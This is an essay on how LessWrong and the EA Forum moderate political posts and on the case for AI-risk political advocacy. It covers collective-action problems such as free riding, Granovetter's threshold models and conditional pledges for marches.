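The EA Forum sorts posts more by subject than by how they are written. Its team wrote this policy during a US presidential campaign, explaining that in its experience partisan discussion polarises public forums, uses up a community's attention and leads to emotional arguments. The forum's guide to its norms still included the policy in July 2026.

Moderators put posts for or against particular candidates on the personal blog. They also put neutral questions about what people think of a candidate there, because the answers would mostly be advocacy, as well as policy questions only loosely connected to the movement's main causes, such as what a politician's position on gun rights means for effective altruists. Posts about policies directly connected to those causes can go on the frontpage, and so can general systems for rating any candidate. The team's example of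 an acceptable policy post was about a campaign to increase Canadian foreign aid, so a post can be about campaigning and still qualify. The team reserved the right to make exceptions, for instance if a party in favour of destroying civilisation were leading the polls in a nuclear-armed country.

The general norms also apply to campaigners. The guide encourages people to inform rather than persuade, but also recommends making action items prominent, for example by linking to a survey at both the beginning and the end of a post. Organisations may not ask their staff or friends to upvote a post. The moderators treat messages on the same topic to more than ten strangers as spam, so anyone planning to send them should write a post instead.

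The most public challenge to the policy came on 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election. Matthew Rendall had posted an argument that one candidate was much better than the other on AI governance, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and concern for people outside the United States, and urged American readers to vote accordingly. The post had 23 karma after about an hour. Moderators then moved it to the personal blog, after which it drew less attention. In *Politics and the EA Forum* (2024), Rendall asked why it had been moved. The site described personal posts as ones on topics not closely related to effective altruism, of interest to few readers or "difficult to discuss rationally". Only the last could apply, and Rendall found it troubling if effective altruists, of all people, couldn't rationally discuss an election that mattered so much to their causes.

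JP Addison, one of the forum's moderators, replied by quoting the policy. Habryka, commenting as a user, wasn't sure he agreed with the placement but thought it consistent, since few topics are harder to discuss rationally than US party politics. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, added that such discussion was difficult but not impossible. Nanda thought hiding these posts by default was a mild measure that would improve the conversation, because newcomers would miss them while experienced members could choose to see them. But Nanda didn't know how many people had changed the setting, and said that if almost nobody had, the policy would amount to stronger censorship. The setting was also confusing to find, and one user insisted that his feed was on its default when he had changed it.

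The commenter lilly objected that the forum had a double standard. Accusations against Nonlinear, a small organisation in the movement, had polarised members and consumed their attention the year before, yet moderators had left them on the frontpage. lilly argued that who becomes president surely matters more, and preferred to let members' votes decide how prominent posts should be. Nanda accepted the inconsistency but thought moderators should hide community drama as well, and distrusted votes because posts that provoke righteous anger often score highly. Another commenter, Jason, replied that disputes within the movement have nowhere else to be discussed, whereas people were already discussing the candidates in many other places. Jason added that US law limits partisan activity by the charity behind the forum, so moderators could create legal trouble by choosing which political posts to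 promote. Jason also worried that almost all those posts would favour one side, while effective altruists would have to work with whoever won.

James Herbert asked for examples of political discussions that had actually harmed the forum. People mentioned posts attacking members for associating with someone on the right, a row over controversial speakers at a conference, and a post about Trump that had drawn 60 comments of doubtful value. One commenter remembered political discussions as quite civil but credited the policy for that. Herbert suggested relaxing the policy and tightening it again if things went wrong. That would be a better test than more argument, since we can't tell from good behaviour under a restriction whether the restriction is needed. Jason's two points are a stronger case for hiding election posts, because they would hold even if every discussion were excellent.

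In 2025, a member who writes about AI governance strategy made a broader complaint. This member didn't want most effective altruists to become partisan, but argued that public silence about politics was harmful. As the member saw it, people took politics less seriously than they should, research that depended on the political situation didn't get done, and the movement poorly understood the US government, probably the most important actor for any of its causes. A commenter cited that year's cuts to US foreign aid, which had surprised most people and were probably the decade's biggest event in global health.

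Others doubted that better discussion would have helped. One thought that winning over more members of Congress would have done almost nothing to stop the cuts. Another suspected that plenty of effective altruists work on politics but avoid writing about it on the forum because being associated with the movement could hurt them. Someone proposed a quota to correct for the membership's political leanings. If 80% supported one party, each person in the other 20% should post four times as often. Someone else replied that the quota would end up covering everything as AI, animal welfare and global health all became partisan. The frontpage rule could have the same problem, since it depends on separating a core cause from the parties that fight over it.

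### How much AI policy there is

Even under these rules, LessWrong receives a fair number of posts on AI policy. Habryka's 2025 spreadsheet put the clearly relevant share at 34% of posts tagged AI, and he guessed that governance and outreach were close to being the most popular subject on the site. His critic's figure was 12 to 15%, or 9 to 13% without the thread's opening post, which its authors had written because they thought there were too few such posts.

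Because Habryka used the broader definition, he and the critic disagreed about posts such as an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter. Habryka counted it as a clear yes because the newsletter almost always discusses policy, while the critic marked it as a maybe. The sample is also small. The critic identified four posts as clearly about policy and a fifth as possibly so. This implies a list of little more than 30 posts, so each disputed post changes the result by about three percentage points.

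Both counts measure what people submitted, so a post can add to Habryka's 34% even if visitors don't see it by default. The defender of LessWrong's system who wanted organisations' news off the frontpage also wanted Mowshowitz's AI newsletters off it, but worried that the "personal" label played them down too much.

Some gaps in coverage have causes other than placement. Participants in the thread noted that many policy writers publish on Substack without copying their work to LessWrong, and that *AI 2027* probably had more influence as a separate website than it would have had as a post. A lawyer who works on AI regulation was surprised that most members seemed unaware that the European Union's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" in its discussion of systemic risks. The frontpage rules would have allowed a post explaining this.

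### Three invented posts

Both forums would probably put an essay on the frontpage if it compared ways for inspectors to check that a country has paused its large training runs. The question will stay relevant as long as people consider a pause, the essay would explain rather than recruit, and it would concern one of effective altruism's main causes.

A second writer names a congressional candidate who has sponsored an AI safety bill, estimates how much each $1,000 would improve the candidate's chances, and asks for donations by Friday. Raemon's test would allow this as evaluation, provided the estimate was honest and readers were free to challenge it. LessWrong would still keep the post on the writer's personal blog, because it concerns a current election and the writer wants something from readers. The EA Forum would also keep it on a personal blog, because it supports a candidate, and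 would do the same if the writer only asked what others thought of the candidate. If the writer published a method for rating any candidate on AI, the EA Forum's policy would allow it on the frontpage, and LessWrong's might.

The third post calls on everyone to join Saturday's march for a pause and says that anyone who stays home can't really care about extinction. This is the kind of rallying Raemon most dislikes, so on LessWrong the post would stay on a personal blog and the writer might be rebuked. The EA Forum's politics policy wouldn't keep it off the frontpage, since it names no candidate and deals with a core cause, but moderators could act on the insult under the civility rule. If the writer replaced the insult with an estimate of what the march would achieve, the EA Forum would have little reason to hide the post, and Raemon would have little to object to. LessWrong would probably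 still keep it off the frontpage, because it would be out of date once the march was over.

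## What is the case for taking up political strategy?

Since 2022, some members of LessWrong and the EA Forum have made several arguments for writing more political posts there. Each relies on premises about the world, for instance that governments could reduce the risk from AI or that the public would support their efforts. Each also needs a premise about what a forum is good at, because someone could accept all the claims about the world and still think the political work belongs in a congressional office.

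### The argument from neglect

The pseudonymous member robo, who wrote *Our current big stupid*, thought the field had given a strange answer to its own question. From 2013 to 2023, people who wanted to stop others from building dangerous AI had mostly researched how to build AI. They considered it gauche to ask governments to outlaw the dangerous kind. robo's argument has roughly four premises:

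- Before AI transforms the world, there will probably be a moment when 40% of people realise that it could take over.
- If that many people were as frightened as robo's readers, governments could do a great deal.
- Governments would need plans for this, and the field doesn't have any.
- LessWrong's members could help to make the plans, but nearly all their posts on AI analyse the AIs.

robo concluded that stopping deadly AI needs less research on AI and more on how to prevent people from building it. The claim about LessWrong's members is the only premise about a forum, and it is modest, because robo wasn't asking them to run campaigns. robo expected that a sufficiently worried United States would treat the manufacture of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, like uranium enrichment. Members should therefore be studying chip supply chains and choke points, which is desk research of a kind that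 LessWrong already does well.

Whether the public has reached 40% depends on the poll question. On the loosest measures, it had reached 40% before robo wrote. In a May 2023 poll covered in The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023), 54% of Americans thought AI would threaten humanity. That August, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72% of voters wanted to slow its development. robo meant something stronger, which polls from September 2026 come closer to measuring. In a Politico survey of 2,064 adults, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 38% very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

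So robo was about right on the numbers, but these people probably aren't as frightened as robo's readers were. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. AI came 11th of 16 issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), although 44% of voters called it very important to their vote. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. robo had also imagined that concern would come from another 1% of the population losing their jobs every month, but it rose fastest after AI agents hacked Hugging Face and Coxon resigned.

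Politicians responded quickly, but not with anything like the controls on uranium. By September dozens of members of Congress were promoting proposals, but Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* found little sign that any would pass. Members disagreed about what to limit and had little time in session before the midterm elections. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban AI that surpasses human thinking, according to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*. The book by Yudkowsky and Soares had persuaded Casar that the danger was real.

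In 2024, one of robo's readers doubted that public opinion would be enough and cited a well-known political science paper, *Testing Theories of American Politics*. In its model of which policies the US government adopts, the preferences of average citizens had a coefficient of 0.03, compared with 0.76 for economic elites and 0.56 for interest groups. Someone else quoted a critic of the paper, Spencer Greenberg, who noticed that the model explains only 7% of the variation in which policies are adopted. That makes the paper a poor guide to what a frightened 40% could achieve, though it doesn't show that the public has more influence than the paper suggests.

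The complaint that nobody has a plan is now out of date. A postscript dated 11 July 2026 to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* welcomes *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*. But the plan depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029. Sanders has been pressing for a treaty between the two, as Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reports, but so far the treaty is only a demand and is not under negotiation. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, an EA Forum post about companies' token gestures towards safety, proposes, much as robo does, preparing plans and people now for a sudden change in opinion, most likely after an AI disaster.

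*The current bottleneck* goes further and says that an extra hour now does more good in advocacy than in research. Part of its evidence is that industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission as civil society did in 2023. It also relies on the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of how far strong political will would lower the risk, though he now estimates a smaller effect. If the post is right, robo's case for political work is stronger, but the case for doing that work on LessWrong is weaker, because a forum can draft and criticise plans but has no particular advantage in getting meetings with the Commission.

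### Reasons for not slowing down

robo was describing an attitude that Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, had challenged about three weeks after ChatGPT came out. Grace, a researcher who surveys AI scientists, complained of a double standard. People in the field had spent some fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, then dismissed any attempt to stop a bad one because it would mean coordinating too many people. Grace argued that slowing down a technology is not obviously harder than making a superintelligence safe, and that people should therefore think about it seriously before giving up. She guessed that some attempts to slow AI would be worthwhile, but mostly she wanted people to stop rejecting the whole category.

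Grace had collected the reasons people gave her for not trying to slow down AI. Some thought nobody can hold back a valuable technology. She answered that societies do it routinely. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide, and hardly anyone tries to clone humans. Others thought a slowdown would require something like a world government. Grace replied that people everywhere avoid eating sand without one, because nobody benefits from eating it, and that if AI is likely to kill its makers, accurate information about the danger could do much to slow them down.

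Another worry was that regulators don't understand AI. Grace replied that ignorant regulators slow things down all the time, usually by accident. People also feared betraying their friends at AI companies. She pointed out that many AI researchers share the concern. In surveys, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10%. She added that people outside the AI safety community could do the campaigning, which makes her essay harder to use as an argument for political work on the forums. She wanted the community to think about slowing AI, but left open who should act.

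Grace uses simple game theory to answer the fear of losing an arms race. Two sides each choose whether to build powerful AI. A side loses 1 unit by building, and a side that builds alone takes the other's 10 units, so each side does better by building, whether or not the other does. She then adds a 50% chance that any building destroys everything both sides own. The table gives the average results, with your own first.

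| | They build | They don't build |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **You don't build** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now your best choice is to do whatever the other side does. With these stakes, building is always the better choice if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never if it is above 90%. In between, two sides that trust each other can both hold back, so talking to a rival may be better than racing. Grace admitted that the numbers were invented. Her friends also objected that a rival's values might be bad enough to justify racing even if destruction were very likely. But the game shows that having a competitor isn't sufficient reason to race.

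Grace also thought the public would be fairly easy to convince, based on conversations with Uber drivers, a make-up artist and her therapist. This was thin evidence, but the polls have since supported her. They count against a view she quoted from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because everyone likes new technology, and expected AI researchers to treat people who advocated it as enemies. The Blaze noted that by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all agreed that it was time to pace AI development.

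One LessWrong reviewer thought the essay had probably been very influential, but disliked much of the advocacy that followed. The arguments that won support were about jobs, copyright, disinformation and the effect on romantic relationships. The reviewer thought that anyone who accepted these arguments would also have to oppose many other technologies, most of which have made people better off. A campaign could therefore slow AI without persuading people of its organisers' own reason for wanting to slow it.

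### Does delay help?

A more basic objection is that politics can only postpone the danger. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic stopped, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. One of robo's commenters argued that any delay would be trivial compared with the time after someone builds the technology, so anyone who could improve the eventual outcome should work on that instead.

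Grace argued that a delay can improve the outcome. Safety research continues during an extra year, relations between governments change, and the public can change its mind very fast, as it did about Covid in February 2020. robo added that governments don't need everyone's cooperation if they restrict chips, which are much easier to control than "ideas that fit on a napkin". Experiments need chips too, so the restriction would also slow research.

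A delay could also make things worse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a slowdown makes a later takeover easier because computing power keeps improving in the meantime. This creates an "overhang" that lets AI advance very suddenly when development resumes. Another of robo's commenters asked what a pause would be for, and could think of three ways to reach lasting safety without solving alignment: a competent world government, brain implants that make people smarter, or genetic enhancement. The commenter thought genetic enhancement was the most likely to work but would take a generation or two, longer than they expected a pause to last. A short delay is therefore most valuable to people who think safety research is making progress and needs a few more years.

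How much effort to put into politics also depends on how promising the alternative looks. Thomas Kwa pointed out in a comment on *Our current big stupid* that in early 2023, Yudkowsky still considered people who attempted AI policy hopelessly naive. Yudkowsky thought they should first try to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, to learn how hard policy is. Kwa thought Yudkowsky should lose a lot of credit for this, given his influence.

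Another commenter used made-up numbers to show how Yudkowsky could reasonably have changed his mind. Suppose he once gave humanity a 50% chance of survival if people worked on alignment and 1% if they worked on a ban instead, and later changed these to 1% and 5%. The ban would still probably fail, but it would now be five times as likely as alignment work to save humanity. By that reasoning, a researcher who gives alignment a 90% chance should keep publishing papers. Someone replied that Yudkowsky had already put alignment's chance of failure closer to 98% by early 2023. If so, he mainly changed his opinion of politics that year.

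Casar's case shows that Yudkowsky was wrong early on to doubt that politicians would listen, but they may still fail to pass a law strict enough to matter, as he expected.

### Ngo's third wave

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, begins his case with the influence these communities already have. In a talk to effective altruists in Boston, shortly before the 2024 US election, he divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. From about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the main ideas, partly on LessWrong. In the second wave, they set up funders, research teams and companies. The third began around the time ChatGPT appeared and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had close ties to effective altruism, collapsed. From then on, Ngo said, the communities' actions could affect whole countries.

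Ngo argued that habits from the earlier waves are dangerous in this one. A start-up can usually do no worse than go bust, so backing many long shots in the hope of a few enormous successes makes sense. But a badly designed AI law could do as much harm as a good one does good. As a warning, Ngo cited environmentalism, which in Ngo's opinion caused climate change by blocking nuclear power. AI safety advocates might likewise obstruct useful safety research, or centralise control over AI and make it easier for someone to seize. Ngo concluded that the advocates need much better thinking about politics and society. They also need people of good character, since politics has few clear lines by which people can tell when they are doing wrong.

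Ngo's argument conflicts with Grace's relaxed attitude to ignorant regulators. Grace is probably right that clumsy rules would slow the industry, but that isn't enough if they mostly slow safety work or the more careful companies. Ngo's argument gives advocates a reason to study policy before they campaign for it, and a public forum is a reasonable place to do that.

Ngo also gave an example of the thinking needed. Ngo argued that technology is giving the most talented people far more influence, while bureaucracy increasingly stops anyone from getting things done. People alarmed by the first trend tend to see AI risk as anarchy, in which any terrorist could make a biological weapon, and want central control. People alarmed by the second fear that a few officials or companies will control AI, and want to spread it widely. Ngo associated the first view with Democrats and the second with Republicans,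 and called for rules with strong checks and balances that both could trust.

Ngo argued that regulation was holding Europe back, citing the US economy's much faster growth than the EU's. A commenter replied that differences in population growth accounted for almost the entire gap. Between 2000 and 2022, the US economy grew by about 55% and the EU's by 35%, while the US population grew by about 20% and the EU's by only 5%. Another commenter noted that the American left also worries about concentrated power, as its campaigns against big technology companies show. Ngo had asked to hear where the theory was wrong, and these replies are a good example of what a forum can contribute to political thinking.

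### Problems that alignment wouldn't solve

The arguments so far have treated politics as a way to stop AI from escaping control. Severin Seehrich and Benjamin Schmidt, who started LessWrong's 2025 thread on governance, argued that people would still need politics if researchers solved alignment. Even if every AI faithfully served whoever ran it, companies and governments would still replace people with AI to save money. They now look after people's interests partly because they depend on people and partly because people can vote. As they depend on people less, both kinds of influence could weaken. Better alignment wouldn't fix this, because each AI would already be doing what the people running it wanted.

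The remedies Seehrich and Schmidt relayed from the report "Gradual Disempowerment" are all institutional: measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's autonomy by law, and cooperating internationally. They also worried that aligned AI could help a totalitarian government stay in power permanently.

One participant in the thread expected the problem to solve itself. If most AIs were aligned and started out with most of the economic power, they would build systems of government that at least protected their share. Another replied that companies mainly want more power, and wouldn't have their AIs set up institutions to limit it. The few biggest projects might coordinate, but only to keep their lead, and fear of that might lead people to block coordination altogether.

 

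The optimistic reply assumes AIs that serve people in general, whereas Seehrich and Schmidt's argument is about AIs that serve their owners.

They also thought that sceptics had underestimated how receptive politicians are. ControlAI, a campaign group, had emailed British lawmakers without any existing contacts, got 60 meetings and persuaded 20 lawmakers to sign a statement on extinction risk. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that ControlAI has since briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and that 112 have supported its campaign for binding regulation. Alfour works with ControlAI, lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than average, and supporting a campaign is easier than passing a law. These results are still good evidence that politicians will listen, but they are weaker evidence for more discussion on LessWrong, since ControlAI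 got them by writing to politicians.

### What could a forum add?

Many replies to these arguments accept that politics matters but doubt that the forums can contribute much. A commenter on robo's post who works on emergency preparedness for AI said that policy conversations were happening elsewhere. People who work for governments often can't share their thinking online, and some policy specialists don't expect LessWrong's users to add much. Seehrich and Schmidt had taken the shortage of posts as a sign of neglect, though members disputed how few posts there were. One of the two later accepted a friend's explanation that many of the most competent people had already moved into governance and had little reason to post.

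The same commenter said that outsiders see LessWrong as libertarian, and more interested in how clever technical friends could save the world than in how governments could. A defender of the site agreed that its policy thinking has a "huge libertarian bent", but named Alexander, Hanson and Mowshowitz as excellent policy thinkers and couldn't name a public forum with a better record. The commenter then narrowed the criticism, saying that good policy posts are rare. A libertarian lean could help members notice the downsides of a bad law, but could also make them too quick to assume no law would work.

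Members are frank about their lack of political skill. One told robo that politics "isn't exactly our strong suit", and another feared evaporative cooling, in which careful thinkers leave and activists replace them. The PauseAI volunteer who recommended emailing politicians as remarkably effective had sent only a few messages and hadn't yet had a reply, so they asked more experienced volunteers for advice. Those volunteers suggested staying in touch, sending useful information and proposing specific actions such as votes or motions, all of which takes practice more than theory.

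Some people think members of online communities should learn politics by doing it. In the discussion of Dai's 2019 post, one commenter recommended working for a party or a member of parliament, even for a few months, helping in a national campaign and attending other groups' debates. Dai had joined places where people do politics, but found that the people there lacked the background, such as game theory, to analyse it in the way Dai wanted. Dai thought people need both experience, to see what happens, and a group to help them work out why it happens and predict what will happen next.

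LessWrong users now discuss some political strategy. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that a president from either party who is concerned about AI risk could easily slow AI development, and invites readers to explain why that is wrong. People who have worked in a White House or on a campaign are best placed to answer, but they are also among the least free to do so in public.

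## Why is it hard for people who agree to act together?

Members who accept the case for political work may still do none of it. One person's donation or presence at a march makes little difference, and nobody wants to be the only one who turns up. Yudkowsky thought acting together is even harder for communities like LessWrong because their members voice their doubts but keep their agreement to themselves.

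### The silent donors

Yudkowsky's *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* (2009) compares two fundraising appeals. At the synagogue he had to attend when he was young, the rabbi and the treasurer explained the year's expenses, and members called out their pledges from their seats. Years later, Yudkowsky ran an online appeal for a nonprofit, identified in the book version as MIRI. His mailing lists reached mostly programmers, libertarians, science fiction fans and the like, who immediately began posting their reasons for not giving. Some questioned MIRI's mission. Others suggested different funders, without offering to contact them.

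Meanwhile, donations were coming in. One donor sent $111.11 with an enthusiastic note, and others wrote that the appeal had finally prompted them to give. But none of them told the mailing lists, so each donor saw objections and no sign that anyone else had given. Yudkowsky compared this to a synagogue where people who refused to pledge stood up to explain why, while those who pledged whispered their pledges.

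Yudkowsky blamed this difficulty on a culture in which people show intelligence by objecting. A conference audience doesn't mind if one questioner after another disputes the speaker's slides, but would find it creepy if they came to the microphone one by one to say they agreed with everything. He also thought that people in this culture are ashamed of strong feelings and think anyone who cares a great deal is naive. He argued that knowledge shouldn't make a group less effective, because a well-informed group can always do what an ignorant one would have done.

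The essay describes the habit vividly but doesn't measure the harm it did. A synagogue's members also know one another and use the building they are paying for, which probably explains some of their generosity.

In *Open thread for December 9* (2013), a LessWrong page for miscellaneous comments, a reader called Tuxedage deliberately did the opposite of what Yudkowsky's donors had done and announced a $5,000 gift to MIRI. Tuxedage gave the essay as the reason for saying so publicly. MIRI's fundraiser offered three-to-one matching for large gifts from new donors, so the gift was worth $20,000. Someone replied that the comment and the essay had got them to donate too. This is only an anecdote, and the matching may have mattered more than the announcement. Another reader asked what the announcement added, since MIRI presumably published its total receipts. Tuxedage answered that you can't tell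 from a total whether the money came from many people or from a few rich ones.

### Leaving it to others

Suppose a community has 1,000 members, and each $100 gift to a campaign produces $300 of benefit, which they all share equally. The giver gets back 30 cents. If everyone gave, each member would pay $100 and receive $300. But whatever the others do, each member saves $99.70 by not giving, so if they care only about themselves, nobody gives and each misses a gain of $200. This is the free-rider problem, and it gets worse as a group grows. In a group of two, the giver would get back $150 and be $50 better off.

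Matching donations doesn't solve the problem. MIRI (2025) had a grant that would match the first $1.6 million given to its 2025 fundraiser dollar for dollar. In the example, a match like that would raise the giver's own return from 30 cents to 60 cents per dollar, which is still less than they gave.

The calculation is different for people who care about others. Someone who values everyone's benefit as much as their own counts the whole $300 and gives. Even someone who values a dollar for another member at only 34 cents would find giving slightly worthwhile. Effective altruists often give to strangers who can't repay them, so selfishness is probably not their main obstacle.

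Unselfish people can still free ride if they disagree about what is good, as members of the EA Forum have discussed. For example, two donors might have $1,000 each. One thinks AI safety is 50% more important than climate change, the other thinks the same of wildlife conservation, and neither sees much value in the other's favourite. If each funds their favourite, each gets what they consider the equivalent of $1,500 spent on climate change, but if both fund climate change, each gets $2,000. By looking for neglected causes, effective altruists may be leaving widely shared ones, such as climate change, for others to fund.

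One participant objected that the example depends on its numbers. If each donor thinks their favourite is ten times as important as climate change, they do far better by funding their own favourites. Another replied that people who disagree that strongly are likely to waste money campaigning against each other, which makes a compromise more valuable. People worried about AI can face the same choice. Someone who wants an international ban and someone who would settle for an American slowdown may each decline to join the other's campaign, even if neither is selfish.

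### Waiting for others

Some people stay home because they expect enough others to go, which makes them free riders, while others stay home because they expect too few. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others they must see join before they join too. His main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also applied the model to strikes, voting and walking out of boring lectures.

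Imagine 100 people in a square, whose thresholds for joining a riot are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 other rioters. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Now replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person breaks a window, but nobody else will join just one rioter, so the riot ends. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter expected newspapers to report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

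Suppose each person joins once the share of people who have already joined reaches their personal threshold. Let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. This can happen while the crowd is still small, even if most people would join a bigger one.

Friends can also affect whether someone joins. Suppose a person will join only when at least half of the crowd has, and 48 of the 100 have joined, including 15 of that person's 20 friends in the crowd. If the person counts each friend as two people, the share who have joined becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Members of an online community may likewise respond more to a few people they know than to the total number taking part.

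A group can fail to act even if everyone in it is keen. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, described a group in which each person needs to see just one other person act. Nobody will go first, so they all wait. But when they simulated people who sometimes acted before seeing enough others act, or failed to act after seeing enough, a little of this randomness could get a stalled group moving. One missing person therefore probably matters less in real life than in Granovetter's example.

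The model also shows why silent donors are a problem. Suppose the 100 people in the square are deciding whether to donate, and the first one donates privately. The person with threshold 1 never finds out, so only one person gives, although all 100 would have given if the first donation had been public. This is an example of pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately agree but each believes the others don't. Yudkowsky used the term for cults, whose members hide their doubts and mistake one another's silence for belief. He thought his own community had the opposite problem because its members hid their support.

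*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a paper on AI agents, summarizes research that found pluralistic ignorance in many groups. College students, for instance, overestimated how comfortable their peers were with alcohol, which helped sustain a drinking culture that many privately disliked. In several studies, people quickly changed their behaviour once they learned what others really thought. A forum could use an anonymous survey to tell members how many others agreed with them, without the rallying that LessWrong's moderators discourage.

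Without a survey, somebody has to speak first. The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reports that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, Evan Hubinger, who also worked there, publicly agreed within minutes. Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz attributed the usual silence of current AI company employees mainly to cultural pressure, and called that autumn's outpouring a "preference cascade". The employees' open letter in July may have been an early part of it. But the Hugging Face hack had also given people a new reason to worry, and many people reacting separately to the same news can look like a cascade.

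Two field experiments suggest that expecting a large turnout can even make people less likely to protest. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, asked more than 1,200 students in Hong Kong about the annual pro-democracy march on 1 July. The day before the march, the researchers told a random subset how many of their classmates planned to go. Students who had guessed too low raised their estimates and became less likely to march, while those who had guessed too high became more likely to. Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, found the same pattern among 1,510 adults in Germany's four largest cities before a climate protest. Each extra percentage point of turnout they expected among others in the study reduced their own chance of going by 0.67 percentage points.

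In both experiments people behaved like free riders. Cantoni and colleagues thought this was most likely in long-running movements and partly democratic places, and that one-off protests against a dictator might work as Granovetter assumed. A campaign that holds a march on AI every few months is more like the Hong Kong case, so its organisers should be careful about boasting that they expect a huge turnout.

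### Promising to go if others do

A conditional pledge, also called an assurance contract, can remove the fear of acting alone. People promise to act only if enough others make the same promise, and if too few do, nobody has to act. Such a pledge would suit Grace's arms-race game, in which each side does best by copying the other. *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes* announced a July 2026 protest to ask the heads of AI companies to pledge that they would stop developing more powerful models if every other major company, and China, did the same.

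MIRI is trying a conditional pledge to organize a march. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks people to pledge to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence. If 100,000 people pledge, MIRI will set a date, normally with at least a month's notice. Otherwise it will put its effort into other strategies. MIRI reasons that large marches can be very powerful but small ones can send the wrong message.

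Raemon, who designed the page, appealed for pledges on LessWrong in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* (2026), when the total was 711. He hoped that once it passed 1,000, people would start to think the march might happen and sign up faster. By the end of May 2026 it had reached 1,056, about 1% of the target, and 1,896 people had signed up for notifications. The total may have risen considerably since, as Scott Alexander advertised the pledge in July, in *Open Thread 443* (2026), and Coxon's warning came two months later. But the slow start suggests that a conditional pledge has its own threshold problem, because people want to see that a march is plausible before they sign up.

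One of Raemon's readers said they would drop everything and fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 people, but not for one of 10,000. Another noted that the school climate strikes began with a single 15-year-old, Greta Thunberg, whose threshold must have been 0. A third suggested starting with 10,000 people in San Francisco, because the first big Moscow rally against election fraud in 2011 had encouraged more people to join the second. Raemon replied that even the first Moscow rally had drawn at least 50,000. He expected a march of 10,000 to take about as much work as one of 100,000, since either would require recruiting many new people and asking famous people for favours.

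Others had practical objections. One couldn't commit to an unknown date because, even with 30 days' notice, they would be free on fewer than half of all days. Another broadly supported the march but disagreed with the page's claim that one country stopping AI development alone isn't useful. Raemon agreed that the page should make more room for people with other reasons to march, and guessed that a protest of that size would need a broader message.

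The pledge also does less to prevent free riding than to reduce fear. MIRI tells prospective marchers that because of the condition, "you can be sure your presence will count", but the condition only guarantees that others will march with them. One more person in a crowd of 100,000 makes almost no difference, so anyone who expects the pledge to succeed can leave it to the others.

### Is agreement worth hearing?

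Announced gifts and public pledges make support more visible, which some members might see as a danger. People have reason to listen to LessWrong because its members criticise even the ideas they like. If members started to applaud instead, an outsider couldn't tell whether all 1,000 supporters of an argument had checked it or only one had.

Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He imagined a reader asking whether he wanted to censor discussion of possible basic problems with his nonprofit's mission. He answered that the donors had already censored half the discussion by keeping quiet. In his view, a group isn't rational if it tolerates only agreement or only disagreement. He wanted people to practise both agreeing and disagreeing, and suggested lessons in which trainees would wear a uniform and applaud everything a speaker said, although he knew the idea would horrify his readers. He liked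 the synagogue's custom of raising objections before or after the appeal, but asked readers who disliked it to at least let both supporters and critics speak.

The synagogue's custom suits a forum poorly. Its members already know what they are paying for, while someone reading an appeal online may never have heard of the project and needs to see the objections before giving. Yudkowsky's more modest request is hard to dispute, because people deciding whether to join something need to know how many others support it. But that number is weak evidence that the supporters are right, since a good objection is just as good when only one person makes it and repeated agreement adds nothing to the argument. A forum can therefore publish a count of donors or pledges and leave the discussion beside it open to criticism. One of Raemon's commenters, for example, pledged to march while disagreeing with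 the book that inspired the march.

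## Does political work damage a community's reasoning?

A published count of supporters does little harm while critics stay to explain why the supporters may be wrong. Opponents of political work on LessWrong often expect the critics to leave. If the critics leave, the forum's opinions can shift even if every remaining member reasons as carefully as before.

### Who leaves

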